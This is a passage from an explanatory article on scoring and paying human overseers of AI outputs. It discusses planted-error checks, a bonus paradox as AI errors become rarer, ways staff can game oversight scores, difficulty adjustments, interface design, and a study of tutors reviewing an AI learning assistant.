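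| Less time per case | Practice | Skimming | Planted errors caught on busy and quiet days |
| More escalations to one reviewer | That reviewer is a specialist | That reviewer approves everything quickly | How often the reviewer changes the answer |

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, shows why one figure isn't enough. According to the EDPS, police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have agreed with the recommendations or simply deferred to them, and a record of the officers' first views would have helped to show which.

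Airport logs show that detection can depend on load. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) spent four months following 22 screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes at a stretch and 19 who worked for the usual 20. Hit rates stayed stable at low and average loads. When the load was high, screeners sped up and caught fewer planted threats, which would have looked like an improvement to an airport that measured only bags per minute.

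### Paying for vigilance

Once an organisation has a score, it may want to link pay to it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this gets more expensive as AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and an overseer who checks carefully corrects an error with probability *q*. The final answer is then right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). Without checking, it is right with probability 1 − *p*. Checking therefore raises the chance of a right answer by only *p* × *q*. If checking a case costs the overseer effort worth *k*, a bonus for each right answer makes it worthwhile only when

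*bonus > k / (p × q)*

Take Ben, who catches 70% of errors, and suppose he would want £1 for the effort of checking each case carefully:

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Bonus needed per right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | £14 |
| 1% | £143 |
| 0.1% | £1,429 |

The employer would owe this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right whether or not Ben checks. Points would barely reward his checking either. If 1% of outputs were wrong and each misclassification lost one point, catching 70% of the errors would add less than 0.02 to his additive score.

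According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might delay adopting the better AI, drop the overseer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less when the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look.

Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects any bonus scheme that depends only on whether final answers are right, including random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The payment needed may grow more slowly than in the table, but it still grows without limit as errors get rarer. Double review of a random sample can therefore measure accuracy without providing an affordable incentive to be vigilant.

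Their remedy is to pay for catching planted errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of Ben's cases, he needs a bonus of about £29 for each one he catches (£1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7)). He would earn the bonus on 3.5% of cases, so the average payment is £1 per case, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to simplified workers who care only about pay and effort and know exactly how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge the AI's ability when they decide how hard to work. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real datasets with simulated workers, so it is unclear how actual staff would respond.

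The model also assumes that extra effort can only correct errors, so it leaves out false overrides. On yes-or-no cases, a real overseer could collect every bonus by overruling every output. To prevent this, the employer would need to penalize false overrides, or also plant correct outputs and reward people for leaving them alone.

### Ways to game the score

Each penalty gives people a way to gain points without checking better. A delegation penalty discourages even justified escalation. In the additive score, if *b* (for needless escalations) is at least as large as *a* (for misclassifications), Chloe can never expect to score higher by escalating a case than by overruling the AI, so her best move when a scan baffles her is to guess.

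A heavy error penalty has the opposite effect. If Ben escalated all 200 cases unread, he would have 20 correct calls and 180 needless escalations, for a score of −0.35 when *b* is 0.5. That score is terrible, but it doesn't depend on *a*. Once a misclassification loses more than 14 points, he would score even lower by checking the cases himself. If only misses carry the heavy penalty, he can avoid it by overruling anything doubtful, and if only false overrides do, he can avoid it by accepting everything.

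It is better to plant some cases that an overseer can't reasonably decide alone, and count escalation as the only correct call on them. Raising the other penalty each time is a poor alternative because it just moves the incentive elsewhere.

People can also game the evidence by pasting the same reason into every box or warning colleagues about a planted case. Such warnings are quite likely if staff already discuss odd cases, so it helps to give different people different planted cases.

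### Scoring people, teams and interfaces

An individual score is useful for training because it can show Ben which kinds of error he misses. Using it to decide pay or discipline is riskier, because the airport research suggests that about 100 planted cases per person are needed, and few organisations will collect that many before the AI changes.

With a team score, a useful sample builds up sooner and people aren't tempted to push hard cases onto colleagues. But it can hide someone who does nothing. Ana, Ben and Chloe together flagged 32 of the 60 wrong outputs they saw, or 53%, though Ana flagged none. Three mediocre overseers could have produced the same figure, so the manager couldn't tell from it that Ana had missed every one of hers.

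Planted cases can help distinguish problems with the person from problems with the interface. If nearly everyone misses the same error, the screen probably hides it or the training never covered it. If one person repeatedly misses errors that others catch on the same screen, that person needs help.

There is a strong case for examining the interface first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users carry almost the entire burden of overseeing AI agents, and that they face a stream of approval requests which they eventually stop reading. They want developers to build interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing, and employers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue. Using the score to blame each user for each careless approval would leave developers and employers with little reason to make these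 changes.

The EDPS similarly says that investigators who blame an accident on "pilot error" may overlook bad procedures or a badly designed cockpit. When an overseer misses an alert, the EDPS recommends asking why there were so many to manage.

Comparisons between individuals also have to allow for difficulty. Suppose ten of Ben's 20 wrong outputs were easy to spot and ten were hard, and he caught nine of the easy ones and five of the hard ones. A colleague with the same ability, but with 18 easy wrong outputs and two hard ones, would catch about 17. Their detection rates would be 70% and 86%, only because Ben had more hard cases.

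The fix is to calculate each person's detection rate separately for easy and hard errors, then average the two rates with the same weights for everyone. Equal weights give both of them 70%. The difficulty rating should come from many people's results. Riz à Porta and colleagues, for example, rated each planted threat by how often screeners across the airport had missed it in a year. Senior reviewers, who receive hard cases by design, should have a separate comparison group.

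### Authority, time and daily work

Even a fair comparison depends on overseers being free to act on what they see. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to be right. The EDPS wants them to be able to override it without fear of explicit or implicit punishment by their employer.

This conflicts with any score that deducts points for false overrides, because the deduction penalizes people for overriding a system that was right. Dropping the deduction would reward people for overruling everything. A reasonable compromise is to use the false-override rate for feedback and attach consequences only to a long-run pattern, never to a single override that the overseer explained at the time. The EDPS itself calls for standard metrics to assess how well human oversight works.

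Overseers at higher levels also need real authority. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so scoring its members on the errors they let through would have been meaningless.

The time people need depends on the judgment they're making. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photo shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. A quota that suits the first task can leave too little time for the second. Before using anyone's score, an employer should check the log to confirm that the person had enough time, and should leave out periods when they didn't or when a manager restricted overrides.

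Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) describe such work from week to week in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

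The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the job. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their feedback changed anything. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A workload questionnaire could easily miss this, because the hours were tolerable but the work seemed pointless.

In week nine, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to change the interface and update the assistant once. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. They also valued comments on their own feedback but wanted them more often. Questionnaire ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their role and performance, rose for seven of the eight tutors. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered,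 and Faas and colleagues think no interface can fix that unless overseers see what their interventions change. With only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, the study can't show how common these problems are, and it didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

The filter would complicate scoring, because when overseers choose their own cases, their error rates partly reflect which cases they chose. An employer could keep the filter for most of the work, but assign overseers a random share of cases and use those for the score.

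The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for good behaviour by the assistant. They noticed that their feedback was contradictory and asked for common guidance. One realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. As with fairness, nobody can count errors without a standard, and if nobody sets one, whichever tutor opens a conversation has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team, the employer or the AI's provider has to set the standard and take responsibility for it.
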